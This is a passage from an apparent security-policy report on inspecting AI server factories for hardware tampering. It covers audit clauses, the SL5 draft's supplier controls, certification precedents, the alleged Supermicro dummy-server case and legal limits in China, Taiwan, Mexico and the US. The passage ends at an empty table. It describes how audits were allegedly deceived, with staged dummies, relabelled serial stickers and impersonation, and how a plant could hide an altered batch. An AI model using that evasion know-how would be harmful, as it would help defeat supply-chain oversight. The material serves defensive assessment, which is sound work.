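Small differences in wording can determine whether an assessor gets access. The supplier terms of another manufacturer, Core Systems, allow inspection by "Buyer and its representatives" on reasonable advance notice. A buyer with that clause could appoint an assessor as its representative to inspect the factory. If the clause named only the buyer, the supplier could refuse the assessor.

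The developer has no contract with the part makers at the bottom of the supply chain. Jabil's *Purchase Order Terms and Conditions* (2026), which the American contract manufacturer applies to its suppliers, are the complete agreement between Jabil and a supplier unless the two have signed something else. In most legal systems, an outsider can enforce a contract only if the parties meant to allow it. So even when a manufacturer has the right to inspect a part maker, the developer can't use that right.

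Factories have decent reasons to restrict visits. An ODM may build racks for two rival cloud companies in adjoining halls, and its confidentiality agreement with each could forbid it to admit the other's guests. If every customer's customer could send an assessor, a busy plant would have visitors every week.

The developer has the most leverage before it signs a contract. A useful clause would name independent assessors chosen by the developer, list tampering as a permitted reason to visit, cover images and machine logs as well as premises, and set the notice period. It should also require the supplier to obtain the same terms from the makers of particular parts, such as the BMC, the transceivers and the power controllers. Nobody could check a broader promise to bind all suppliers at every tier.

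The clause should also list legal entities. *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the server maker Supermicro shares its manufacturing site in Taoyuan with Ablecom and Compuware, two companies run by brothers of its chief executive. Supermicro paid them about $983 million over three fiscal years. A right to audit Supermicro alone might not cover the other two companies' operations at the same site.

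### What the SL5 draft asks of suppliers

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is the obvious place for a developer to look for stronger terms, and its supply-chain controls cover most of the relevant subjects. Under these controls, the developer should pass its security requirements down through its main contractors to the relevant subcontractors, and continuously assess all suppliers against the same criteria, including security, integrity and authenticity. It should inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. It should also keep an inventory of suppliers that records what each provides and how critical it is.

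How far down the supply chain these duties extend depends on how the developer gets its machines. The draft calls for checks that reach "fourth- and fifth-party" suppliers. In risk management, a company's direct supplier is a third party, so a fifth party is at tier three. If the developer buys racks directly from an ODM, tier three includes some obscure part makers. If it rents, the cloud company is at tier one, the server brand at tier two and the ODM at tier three. The circuit board's maker is then a sixth party, beyond the range of the checks.

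The inventory has a similar problem. The NIST control on which the draft builds covers only tier-one suppliers, although the draft's guidance covers "all suppliers". A developer that followed the narrower text could leave every ODM off its list.

Most of these hardware controls are largely instructions to apply SP 800-161, NIST's guide to managing supply-chain risk, which NIST wrote mainly for US federal agencies. That is reasonable for a first draft, but the guide leaves many decisions to whoever adopts it. For instance, the control on assessing suppliers allows an independent third party to do the review, and suggests looking at documented processes, intelligence and public information. A developer could satisfy it with questionnaires, without sending anyone to a factory. An assessor who finds this control marked as met should ask who visited which plant, and when.

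The draft is more specific about accelerators. It recommends that developers test a sample before accepting a delivery, to verify that memory isolation keeps the host computer out, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests are a worthwhile check that the security features work, but they would not reveal an extra component elsewhere on the board.

One control in the draft could apply to factory staff. It calls for screening people with access to hardware development environments or critical components, and a technician at a repair bench has that access. Taken literally, this would require a developer to have an ODM run background checks on staff in Taiwan and Juárez to an American company's standard. Local employment and privacy law might not allow this, and the draft doesn't explain how to get the ODM to agree.

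In their main text, Thiergart and colleagues ask for outside help with three open questions. The supply-chain security question is about malicious content in data, such as poisoned training material, and the other two are about staff vetting and network links. None of the three covers how a developer gets anyone inside a server factory, a question that seems at least as unsettled.

### Outsiders who already get in

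Factories admit outsiders all the time, for purposes other than tampering. The lengths and intervals below are typical figures and vary by plant.

| Visit | Who goes | What they examine | Length | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer quality audit | The customer's engineers | Process settings, defects, training, records | 1–3 days | Before approval, then often yearly |
| ISO 9001 quality certification | A certification firm | The quality management system | About 18 auditor-days for the first audit of a plant with 4,000 workers | Shorter checks yearly, renewal every three years |
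| Responsible Business Alliance audit | An approved audit firm | Labour, safety, environment, ethics | 2–5 days | About every two years |
| Common Criteria site audit | A licensed laboratory, sometimes with the certifying body | Protection of chip designs, products and keys | 1–3 days | About every two years |

Customer quality audits get closest to the machines. The engineers know what a normal line looks like and can ask why a placement program changed or why a board went to the bench twice. An important customer can ask in great detail. Tech4Gamers' *NVIDIA Reportedly Nitpicks Suppliers and Criticizes Minor Issues* relays a claim that Nvidia now faults suppliers over small process and equipment issues it used to overlook, supposedly as a bargaining tactic. The evidence for that motive is thin, but Nvidia's power to ask such questions is consistent with the inspection terms in its purchase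 order.

An assessor may find it easier to join a customer's audit than to arrange a separate visit. The customer already has the right to be there, the plant is expecting a team, and one more person with a list of serial numbers would disrupt little. But the customer sets the agenda, and an engineer whose bonus depends on shipping racks on time may not want to spend time at the repair bench.

Labour audits are a better precedent for outsiders who represent nobody in the supply chain. The Responsible Business Alliance is an industry group whose members include many electronics brands and their manufacturers. Under its audit programme, an independent firm inspects the plant, reads payroll and attendance records, and interviews workers away from their managers. The attendance records would be useful to an assessor because they can show who was on shift when a board left its normal route.

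In 2012, the Fair Labor Association examined three Foxconn plants in China at Apple's request. It spent about 3,000 staff hours and surveyed about 35,000 workers. The association was not a Foxconn customer, and it published unflattering findings. Foxconn, the world's largest ODM, could therefore accommodate a long outside investigation when Apple, its most valuable customer, wanted one. Public outrage helped Apple insist on this one, but there is no comparable outrage about server security.

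Labour auditors have also learned to expect deception. Factories have kept a second set of time cards to show visitors and coached workers on what to say. Auditors respond by comparing records from different departments, such as production counts and the hours on time cards. An assessor can compare repair logs with door logs in the same way.

### Certified chip plants, and whether server plants could follow

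Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A licensed laboratory does the evaluation, and a government or government-approved body reviews it and issues the certificate. For chips in bank cards and passports, evaluators also examine the sites where companies design and make them, because someone who steals a key or alters a chip at the plant could compromise the chip's security even if its design has no flaws.

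Each product evaluation used to include its own site visits, so several laboratories a year might check the same security measures at a busy chip plant. Under site certification, which dates from 2007, a plant is evaluated once and later product evaluations can reuse the result. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has certified sites across Asia this way, including TSMC plants in Taiwan.

The plant first writes a document describing what it does, what it has to protect and how it protects it. The laboratory checks whether those measures would be adequate, then visits to see whether people follow them. Its staff look at entrances and alarms, how the plant separates its networks, who can open design files and how products leave. They also check that the plant accounts for every chip, including those it destroyed. An assessor would want the same reconciliation for BMC chips, but in this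 case an outside laboratory has confirmed that the plant does it routinely.

Several features would transfer well to server assembly. Many customers ask ODMs similar questions, as they do chip plants, and a reusable certificate would reduce the number of visits. The evaluator works for a licensed laboratory, so a rival cloud company learns nothing. Governments have already agreed on much of the method, and some laboratories have experience with this kind of Taiwanese site.

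Labour costs wouldn't prevent factory visits either. Nvidia says more than 350 factories contribute to its Vera Rubin racks. If two auditors spent two days at each of 350 plants every two years, they would need 700 auditor-days a year on site. If each auditor spent 70 days a year inside factories and the rest travelling and writing, ten people could do the visits for an entire generation of hardware. Their cost would be tiny compared with that of the racks, which sell for nearly $4 million each. More thorough visits might need 30 people, which would still be affordable.

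The main obstacle to certifying server factories is that nobody requires it. Chip plants accept certification because card networks and passport offices insist on certified chips. If the few companies that buy most AI servers made a certificate a condition of purchase, the ODMs would probably obtain one within a product generation or two. A single developer that asked for one would more likely be refused.

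A server is also much harder to fit into the scheme than a card chip. A certificate for the rack plant would not cover the plants that supplied it, and product lines change nearly every year. Certifying particular rooms before whole factories would make sense, starting with those for loading firmware, repairing boards, installing keys and packing. One person working alone in any of these rooms can alter a unit, and the rooms' purpose stays the same when the product changes.

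Even then, an assessor shouldn't treat the certificate as evidence about a particular rack. It would mean that a competent outsider found good controls on a certain date. An SL5 attacker might have recruited the person who runs those controls, or might be the government of the country where the plant operates. The certificate would make tampering by lone insiders and casual intruders less likely, and it would give the assessor more reason to trust the plant's logs, but somebody would still need to examine the delivered machines.

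### The Supermicro dummy servers

The most instructive public test of site visits is a criminal case about servers that were allegedly not where they were supposed to be. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges on 19 March 2026 against three people linked to Supermicro. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Supermicro is not a defendant. The account below is the prosecutors' allegation unless another source is given.

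US rules require a licence to send servers with advanced Nvidia chips to China. Liaw and Chang allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, order the servers as if for itself. The machines, many of them assembled in the United States, went to Supermicro's site in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

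Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious and, as Company-1's orders grew, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

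For the first audit, in late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Supermicro's own staff. A stricter audit followed in August 2025. According to the indictment, as reported in Gerut (2026), *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, Sun and Chang prepared for it by filling Company-1's warehouses with dummy servers, non-working replicas in Supermicro boxes. Sun estimated that the job would take about 100 people, plus forklift drivers, meals and a shuttle bus to the hotel. During the audit, Supermicro's compliance worker was elsewhere, at entertainment paid for by Company-1. Sun then texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and placed further orders within days.

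In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent its own officer to check on the servers. Before the visit, Sun and a broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded this. During the inspection, Sun allegedly introduced himself as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered the officer's questions.

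In an earlier inquiry in 2024, after Supermicro's auditor resigned, a board member reviewed 11 export transactions and also found no sign that anyone had tried to evade the rules (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest*). The alleged scheme was already running by then, but public accounts don't show whether any of the 11 transactions involved Company-1.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and sentencing is set for September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court moved the trial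 from November 2026 to March 2027, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). Sun's plea does not prove every detail in the indictment or any of the allegations against Liaw.

Supermicro (2026) announced in August that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that any current senior manager knew of the scheme. The company dismissed some staff and took other personnel action in sales, technical support and business development, for breaching company policy or its code of conduct. Investigations outside the company continue. In July, authorities in Taiwan detained four employees for questioning over sales to a technology company. *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026) reports that by October the company had disclosed a grand jury subpoena, and subpoenas and inquiries from the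 securities regulator, the Commerce Department and foreign authorities.

If the allegations are true, the August auditors counted boxes and labels. Both are easy to fake, and a fake label with a genuine serial number will match the paperwork. A dummy server can't boot, so switching on a few randomly chosen machines, or requiring attestation from a few of the chips, would very likely have exposed the arrangement.

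Catching an implant would be much harder. A tampered server still works and holds its own genuine keys, so the check that exposes a dummy does little to reveal a hidden component. Hiding an implant may also take less effort, since it may only require keeping visitors from opening a particular tray, whereas Company-1 had to fake thousands of servers it no longer had, with a crew of about 100. If the altered units shipped last month, the plant has nothing left to hide, and its managers can show the assessor round without deceiving anyone.

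The people under inspection allegedly controlled it by influencing who did the audit, knowing when it would happen, preparing what the auditors would see and supplying a person to answer questions. Each of these would help conceal tampering just as well as theft. A plant that wanted to hide an altered batch could give the assessor clean units to examine, which would be cheaper than building dummies and far more convincing.

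By contrast, the surveillance footage is encouraging because it survived and reached prosecutors, who published stills from it. Someone planning a visit should therefore ask for a tour and for video from the days before it.

### Planning a visit

The assessor has to decide how much notice to give before a visit. No amount is best everywhere, and the contract may already settle the question, since terms like those of Core Systems require reasonable notice.

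| Notice | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date, weeks ahead | The right engineers, interpreters and records are ready | The plant has time to stage things |
| An agreed two-week window, with a call the day before | Staging on the alleged Supermicro scale becomes very difficult | The team has to wait nearby, perhaps for days |
| None | The plant can prepare almost nothing | Guards may refuse entry, key staff may be away, and other customers' products may be on view |
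| A resident inspector | Someone sees ordinary days and night shifts | A full-time salary, and the resident may grow too friendly with the plant |

The two-week window is probably the best choice for a first visit. It gives the plant time to clear the visit with its lawyers and other customers without letting it rehearse for a particular day. Visits in China need more preparation, because Chinese law may restrict what a foreign auditor can examine or take away. Large customers sometimes station their own engineers at an ODM's plant. If the developer's cloud company has one there, an hour with that engineer could be more useful than the official tour.

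Short notice helps little if the plant chooses which machines are inspected. The assessor should choose serial numbers after arriving, from a list supplied by the buyer rather than the plant. Random choice is fairest and hardest to anticipate, but it is far better at finding widespread fraud than at finding a single altered machine. Suppose an assessor faced 2,107 machines, as in the alleged Supermicro audit, and wanted a 90% chance of picking at least one altered machine.

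| Bad units among 2,107 | Units to pick at random |
|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| 211 (10%) | 22 |
| 21 (1%) | 218 |
| 1 | 1,897 |

These figures assume that the examination detects every bad unit tested. An assessor could test 22 machines in a full day but could not feasibly test 1,897. To find a targeted implant, the assessor does better to choose units using the factory's repair and test records. A sensible sample would combine perhaps 20 random units with every unit that has a suspicious history. Sampling burdens the plant because each selected tray may ship late. If a laboratory has to take a tray apart, the developer could lose hardware worth as much as $200,000.

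Most of the servers that matter to a developer have already left the factory, but the assessor can still choose some by serial number and ask the plant to produce their complete histories during the visit. The IPC-1782 draft sets reporting times of at most 48 hours, which is a fair deadline, so the team should make the request on the first morning. A long delay past the deadline may only mean that the database is slow, but it also gives someone time to edit the records.

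For units still on the line, an assessor can photograph a board before its covers go on, put a private mark or seal on the tray, and let it continue as normal. When it reaches the data centre, a colleague compares it with the photographs. This checks for tampering during the remaining factory steps and the whole journey. Everyone at the plant will know which trays the visitors marked, so a careful attacker would leave those alone. Photographing 50 boards and keeping secret until delivery which ones will be checked would reduce this problem, if the plant allows photography.

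Switching on a full GB300 NVL72 rack takes well over 100 kilowatts and liquid cooling, which an ordinary warehouse can't supply. The rack-test hall can, so the assessor should arrange to be there while the plant runs its normal tests, and add a few of their own. In a warehouse, the assessor could instead give a tray only enough power to run its BMC. If the BMC reported the expected parts, that would rule out an empty shell, but the tray could still be a working replica that reports false data.

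The cryptographic check takes minutes once a machine is running. The assessor needs the chip maker's list of genuine keys and should get it directly from the chip maker before travelling. A valid answer shows that the genuine chip is present but not what else is on the board, so the team should use the remaining time to take off covers and compare the layout with the approved design.

The assessor should send at least two people, so that one can stay with the selected machines while the other deals with the hosts. At least one should have worked on a production line. The team should bring its own interpreter, since a plant employee can soften a technician's answer in translation. It should also pay for its own meals and hotel, and ask everyone who answers questions for proof of their employer and role.

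## What the law lets an outsider collect in China, Taiwan, Mexico and the United States

National law determines whether a private assessor may inspect a factory and interview its staff, whether the factory may release its records, and whether those records may leave the country. In Taiwan, Mexico and the United States, the owner's consent is enough for most of this. In China, an assessor's request may be illegal even if the factory and its customer are willing to meet it.

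Chinese law matters even for a rack assembled in Texas, because an assessor who traces its bare boards, transceivers or cables to a second- or third-tier supplier will often find that supplier in China.

### China's rule on supply-chain investigations

On 7 April 2026 China's State Council, its cabinet, published Order No. 834, the country's first regulation dedicated to supply-chain security. *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* (Yu, Jiang and Jia, 2026) translates the full text. Article 13, a single sentence, provides that if anyone violates Chinese laws, administrative regulations or departmental rules by investigating supply chains or collecting information about them within China, the relevant departments shall deal with the violation in accordance with the law.

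Article 13 therefore depends on a breach of some other rule. Yu and colleagues summarise it as a ban on unauthorised audits, which goes further than their own translation, since the order creates no system for authorising audits. Debevoise's *China’s New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), a briefing from an American law firm, treats the article as a restatement of bans already in laws on espionage, data security and statistics.

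It is hard to tell how much those bans cover. Another law firm's alert, White & Case's *China issues new supply chain security regulations*, notes that Article 13 doesn't define "investigation" or specify how closely one must relate to a supply chain. According to the alert, the article also covers breaches of "relevant national provisions". The Justice Ministry's explanation of the order has a similar phrase, but Yu and colleagues' translation of the article does not. These provisions might include rules less formal than a published regulation, which a foreign assessor could have trouble finding.

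*State Council Order No. 834* (2026), by the German law firm GvW, warns companies not to treat a separate violation as unlikely. It advises them to get a legal review before sending questionnaires to suppliers or auditing their sites.

The espionage law is the most worrying of the other rules. Under Article 4 of the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), espionage includes stealing, spying out, or illegally buying or providing any document or data "related to national security or interests". The offender needn't work for a spy agency. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that the law was ambiguous enough for any document to qualify.

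That warning comes from a rival government, and the law's wording is narrower than the warning implies. If a plant willingly shows a customer its own solder images, the customer has not stolen them. But it is less clear what "illegally providing" covers, and the plant's engineers face as much legal risk from it as the visitor does.

In China, state security officers can question people, examine their electronic equipment and take documents. A provincial office can stop anyone suspected of espionage from leaving the country. The law punishes espionage too minor to be a crime with up to 15 days' detention and, in most cases, a fine of up to 50,000 yuan (about $7,000).

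Chinese law requires any citizen or organisation that discovers espionage to report it promptly to the authorities and to keep any counterespionage secrets it learns. If an assessor found an implant at a Chinese plant, the plant's staff might therefore have to tell state security before they told their customer, and officers could then order them to say nothing. If the Chinese state had planted the implant, the report would go to the government responsible. This is a good reason to examine suspect boards after delivery, outside China.

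### Investigators and auditors China has punished

Chinese authorities have acted against several organisations whose work resembles part of an assessor's job.

| Date | Organisation | Its work | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mintz Group | Background checks on companies | Raided its Beijing office, detained staff and fined it about $1.5 million |
| December 2023 | Kharon | Data on sanctions risks | Imposed countermeasures |
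| October 2025 | TechInsights | Taking chips apart | Barred people in China from dealing with it |
| August 2026 | Responsible Business Alliance | Factory audits | The same |
| August 2026 | Altana Technologies | Supply-chain mapping | The same |
| August 2026 | Compliance Testing LLC | Testing electronics | The same |

Due-diligence firms worry most about the Mintz case, because the authorities detained five of Mintz's Chinese employees. In March 2025 Mintz said all five were free. Debevoise notes that the raid and fine reportedly followed work on forced labour in Xinjiang, in western China. Officials fined Mintz under the Statistics Law for conducting surveys on behalf of foreigners without approval. If an assessor sends the same questionnaire to 40 Chinese part makers, officials could treat that as an unapproved survey too.

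TechInsights, a Canadian firm, helped reveal how Huawei's AI chips work, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025). Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025) reported that China has banned dealings with the firm, in particular sending it data or sensitive information. An assessor might well hire such a firm to open a suspect chip. If the assessor chose TechInsights, a Chinese part maker could not lawfully send it a known good sample for comparison.

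Morrison Foerster's *MOFCOM Places the Responsible Business Alliance on China’s Countermeasure List* (2026) reports that on 5 August the Commerce Ministry barred people and organisations in China from dealing with the alliance. This closes, at least for now, one of the few established ways for an outsider to enter an electronics factory in China. In its order, the ministry said only that the alliance "assisted and supported" US sanctions related to Xinjiang. On a strict reading, the ban also covers foreigners while they are in China, and a company that uses the alliance's questionnaires may be taking a risk even if it never contacts the alliance.

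The same order listed Altana. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times sets out the case against it in *A GT investigation examines the funding, government ties and questionable business practices* (2026). The article says that laboratories estimate where a product came from, Altana's software links companies and shipments, and US officials use the results to decide what to investigate. It also cites a July 2026 contract in which the US Department of Homeland Security committed nearly $7.5 million to Altana. In a separate decision on the same day as the order, China listed Compliance Testing for helping the US telecoms regulator act against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China places U.S. firm Compliance Testing LLC on countermeasure list* (2026).

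As far as is publicly known, none of these organisations got into trouble for looking for tampering. Most had worked on Xinjiang or helped the US government restrict Chinese companies, and TechInsights had exposed a Chinese national champion's secrets. An assessor who checks one batch of boards for a developer is doing fairly different work, but one who reports to a US agency or maps whole industries is doing something much more similar. Debevoise adds that China has used its lists of foreign companies relatively rarely.

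### Which requests a Chinese plant could answer

Lawyers disagree about how far Article 13 restricts ordinary supplier checks. Sidley's *China's New Supply Chain Security Regulations* considers them generally defensible if they are proportionate, necessary and part of a normal compliance process, but advises care with detailed mapping, questions about sourcing, and facility audits for foreign regulatory purposes. White & Case expects officials to concentrate on activities they think undermine national interests. GvW and Yu and colleagues favour a more cautious reading, under which a supplier audit that would be routine elsewhere could break the law.

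A search for tampering doesn't fit neatly into either category. It may concern only 36 boards, like an ordinary quality complaint, but it seeks to find out whether a state altered them, and China is an obvious suspect. The following estimates assume that a private assessor with no connection to a foreign government is asking a Chinese board maker for help.

| Request | Likely legal risk | Reason |
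|---|---|---|
| Electrical test results for 36 boards, by serial number | Low | Customers ask for these after ordinary faults |
| Inspection images of the same boards | Low to moderate | They show a design that usually belongs to a customer |
| Names of the technicians who repaired them | Moderate | They are personal information |
| A foreign assessor's tour of the repair area | Moderate | It looks like a customer visit but has a security purpose |
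| All the plant's suppliers, and where else it could buy | High | This is supply-chain mapping |
| Whether state security officers have visited the plant | Very high | The answer could be a state secret |

An assessor would most like an answer to the last question, but nobody should ask a worker in China to give one. For the low-risk requests, it is probably safest to have a Chinese lawyer review the wording and then have the ODM's quality engineers ask under their existing supply contract. The assessor then gets the evidence second-hand, through a company that may itself be under suspicion.

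The assessor's conclusions can also create legal risk. Article 15 of Order 834 lets officials investigate foreign companies that interrupt normal business with Chinese firms or discriminate against them. GvW thinks this could cover a company that treats China as high-risk and moves its purchasing elsewhere, or one that maps supply chains in detail. The penalties include trade bans. Debevoise warns that people in China who fail to carry out these measures may be unable to leave the country.

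The Commerce Ministry issued procedures for these investigations on 24 June, according to Akin Gump's *China’s Mechanism for Industrial and Supply Chain Resilience and Security* (2026). A developer that follows an assessor's recommendation to replace every Chinese transceiver may expose itself to an investigation. But if the assessor reports that a particular model failed a firmware check, the developer can defend dropping that model as a quality decision, which Sidley says the order doesn't prohibit.

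### Getting Chinese records out of the country

Even if the board maker agrees to supply the test results, Chinese law may restrict their export. The National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) places special export controls on "important" data, with fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for serious violations. Important data needs a security assessment by the national cyberspace regulator before it leaves China. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, write that no unified catalogue is detailed enough for a company to be certain whether its data is important.

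More recent rules make this less of an obstacle. The data-flow rules of 2024, reproduced by the legal database CYRILLA, require no assessment for data that no authority has announced as important. Article 3 of the *Provisions on Facilitating and Regulating Cross-border Data Flow*, as published by Lexis China, exempts data from international manufacturing from the export formalities if it contains no personal or important data. Conventus Law reports further guidance from the regulator that a company won't face a penalty merely for failing to identify its important data if its sector has no standards and officials haven't told it to do so.

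Test results for a few boards can therefore probably leave China without an assessment. That could change once the government names the "key sectors" mentioned in Order 834. Faegre Drinker expects new limits on data collection and transfer in those sectors (*China Doubles Down on Anti-Foreign Sanctions Efforts*), and Sidley sees signs that they will include integrated circuits.

Repair logs, door logs and video usually identify workers. China's personal information law normally requires separate consent from each worker, or another legal basis, before a factory sends that worker's data abroad. For repair logs, the factory could replace names with codes. An assessor could then establish that "technician 14" handled three suspect boards without knowing who that is.

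Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without official approval, with fines of up to 5 million yuan in serious cases. A private assessor is neither, so the article doesn't stop a factory from answering a private assessor's requests. But if the assessor later gives the records to American prosecutors, Chinese officials could argue that the factory had used the assessor as a go-between, and the law's text doesn't settle whether they would be right.

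A government evaluation institute such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a harder case. The center has no police powers, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls against Chinese companies. A cautious Chinese lawyer would probably advise a factory not to send the center anything directly.

Order No. 835, published on 13 April 2026, deals with foreign governments that assert authority over conduct in China. Article 6, as translated in Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), lets the Justice Ministry identify a foreign measure as improper, after which nobody may carry it out or help to do so. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* describes the first two cases, in May and August. Both concerned European Union investigations into foreign subsidies, one involving the scanner maker Nuctech and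 the other the retailer JD.com.

In the JD.com case, China objected to EU demands for what it considered extensive and unnecessary information about operations in China, though it didn't dispute the EU's right to investigate. Order 835 shouldn't apply to a voluntary private assessment, because that isn't a foreign state's measure. But China could make the same objection if a US agency ordered a developer to obtain factory records. Chinese companies can apply for an exemption, but CMS found no public example of how that would work.

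### Taiwan: other companies' secrets

In Taiwan, a willing manufacturer can generally admit a foreign assessor and let staff answer questions. The main legal constraint is that many of the secrets the assessor could see belong to the manufacturer's customers. An assessor on a line that builds GB300 trays could see Nvidia's board designs, perhaps a cloud company's rack design, and the manufacturer's own process settings.

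Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act protects information that isn't generally known in its field, has economic value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to protect it. Someone who obtains or discloses such a secret without authority can go to prison for up to five years, or for one to ten years if they intend it to be used abroad or in mainland China. A foreign assessor would nearly always be taking the information abroad. This is not an offence if the owner gives permission, but if an ODM engineer emails a customer's design file without asking, both the engineer and the assessor may have committed one.

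The penalties are heavier for trade secrets about what Taiwan calls national core key technologies. Under 2022 amendments to the National Security Act, someone who takes these secrets for a foreign state, for China or for a body either controls faces five to twelve years in prison. Others who take them intending to use them abroad face three to ten years. The government's first list of these technologies, in December 2023, included chipmaking processes at 14 nanometres and below and some advanced packaging, but not server assembly.

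In August 2025 prosecutors charged three people under these provisions over the copying of documents about TSMC's 2-nanometre process, some of which they allegedly photographed. An assessor touring a server plant has little reason to fear such a charge, but a request to a chip plant needs much more care. A British or American government institute should be especially careful, because it is part of a foreign state. Assessors rarely need process recipes. Records of how many dies the plant made, shipped and destroyed, and of who had access to the photomasks, are more useful.

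Taiwan has no general ban on sending factory records abroad. Some technical data needs an export permit, but ordinary test results and repair logs should rarely need one. Under the Personal Data Protection Act, a factory can send its workers' personal data abroad if it has a lawful reason to disclose it, though officials can restrict such transfers in certain circumstances.

Customer confidentiality is probably the most common reason for refusing a visit, and the assessor can reduce the problem before travelling. The ODM should list the companies whose secrets the visit could expose, and each should sign a short letter naming the assessor, the serial numbers, the types of record and who may read the results. If a customer won't permit copying, the ODM can let the assessor read its records in a room at the plant. This is better than no access, but nobody else can later check what the assessor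 saw.

### Mexico: records controlled from abroad

Most export plants in Mexico operate under IMMEX, a programme that lets them import parts temporarily without paying the usual duties, provided they export the finished goods. The rules don't stop a plant from admitting a private assessor, but they give the assessor no right to enter. Foreign assessors paid from abroad can usually enter Mexico as business visitors for up to 180 days.

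IMMEX also creates evidence. Each company must run an inventory system, described in an annex to Mexico's trade rules, that matches temporary imports with exports and is open to the tax authority. Customs staff usually run it, so its entries give a partial check on the production database. The system normally counts part numbers, not individual units, so it can reveal missing chips but can't show which server received an altered one. Plants must also document the scrap they destroy and normally keep customs and accounting papers for five years.

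Mexican labour law doesn't prevent voluntary interviews. But workers may fear for their jobs, so the assessor should agree with the plant and any union that nobody will be penalised for answering or refusing. If an inspector is stationed at a plant for months through a Mexican contractor, the contractor may need to register, because Mexico has banned most labour subcontracting since 2021, except for specialised services by registered firms.

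In Mexico, a plant can send personal data to its owner more easily than to an assessor. Under the data protection law adopted in March 2025, a company generally needs a worker's consent to transfer their data to an outsider, but not to transfer it within a corporate group that follows common policies. A Wiwynn plant in Juárez could therefore send its door logs to its parent in Taiwan more easily than to an assessor on site. The parent couldn't then pass them on freely, because it would take on the same duties as the plant.

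The parent usually controls the production records as well. In a typical export plant, a foreign company owns the parts and often the machines, and its Mexican subsidiary charges a fee for the work. The manufacturing database may run in Taiwan, and the plant manager may be able to look up one board's record but not export a year of repair history. Some foreign manufacturers also use a "shelter" company, which employs the workers and holds the import permits, so a request should name the subsidiary, the parent and any shelter company. Only the customs and accounting records have to be available in Mexico, so a manager who says the repair logs are in Taipei may be telling the truth.

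### A plant in Texas with its database in Taiwan

In the United States, a plant's owner can admit almost anyone, and employees may talk to an assessor. Texas lets people record their own conversations without telling the other participants, though a sensible assessor would tell them anyway. Texas's main privacy law doesn't cover people in their role as employees, so it wouldn't prevent a plant from sharing door logs. A separate Texas law restricts the disclosure of fingerprints and face scans, which matters if the doors use them.

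Trade-secret law and export controls still apply. US rules can treat showing controlled technical data to a foreign national as an export, even inside a Texas factory. Whether this requires a licence depends on the data and the person's nationality, and some of the chip rules have exemptions. Serial numbers and door logs are unlikely to cause problems, but detailed instructions for making an accelerator board might. The plant should know the team's nationalities before the visit.

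Suppose Wistron's Fort Worth plant agrees to help, but its manufacturing database runs on servers in Taiwan. A technician in Texas may be able to view a board's history, but the American subsidiary may have no authority to copy it for an outsider, because the parent owns the database and customers own some of the information in it. A technician who prints it without permission may break trade-secret law in both countries. The assessor needs the parent's written consent as well as the plant's, and should get it before traveling to Texas.

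Where the records are stored also affects how far the assessor can trust them. A database administrator in Taiwan could change the records of a board that has never left Texas. Video, door logs and the original logs on the placement machines are more likely to be stored at the plant, where the subsidiary can release them and an administrator abroad may not be able to edit them. However, factories delete these records soonest. An assessor should ask early where the plant stores each type of record, which company owns it and who can change it.

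If Foxconn's Shanghai-listed subsidiary kept production data from Houston or Guadalajara on a server in Shenzhen, Article 36 would restrict its release to American police, because the article covers all data stored in China, wherever it originated. The 2024 data-flow rules restrict a private assessor less. According to Lexis China, they exempt personal information from the export formalities if a company collected it overseas and sent it to China for processing. A developer can avoid this problem by requiring in its purchase contract that the plant keep a complete copy of its records in the United States.

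### The four jurisdictions compared

In this table, "settled" means the law gives a fairly clear answer. "Practice" means the law leaves the matter to companies' usual practice. "Uncertain" means the answer depends on undefined terms or official discretion. The entries cover voluntary access by a private assessor.

| Jurisdiction | May the assessor inspect and interview? | May the factory hand over records? | May the records leave the country? |
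|---|---|---|---|
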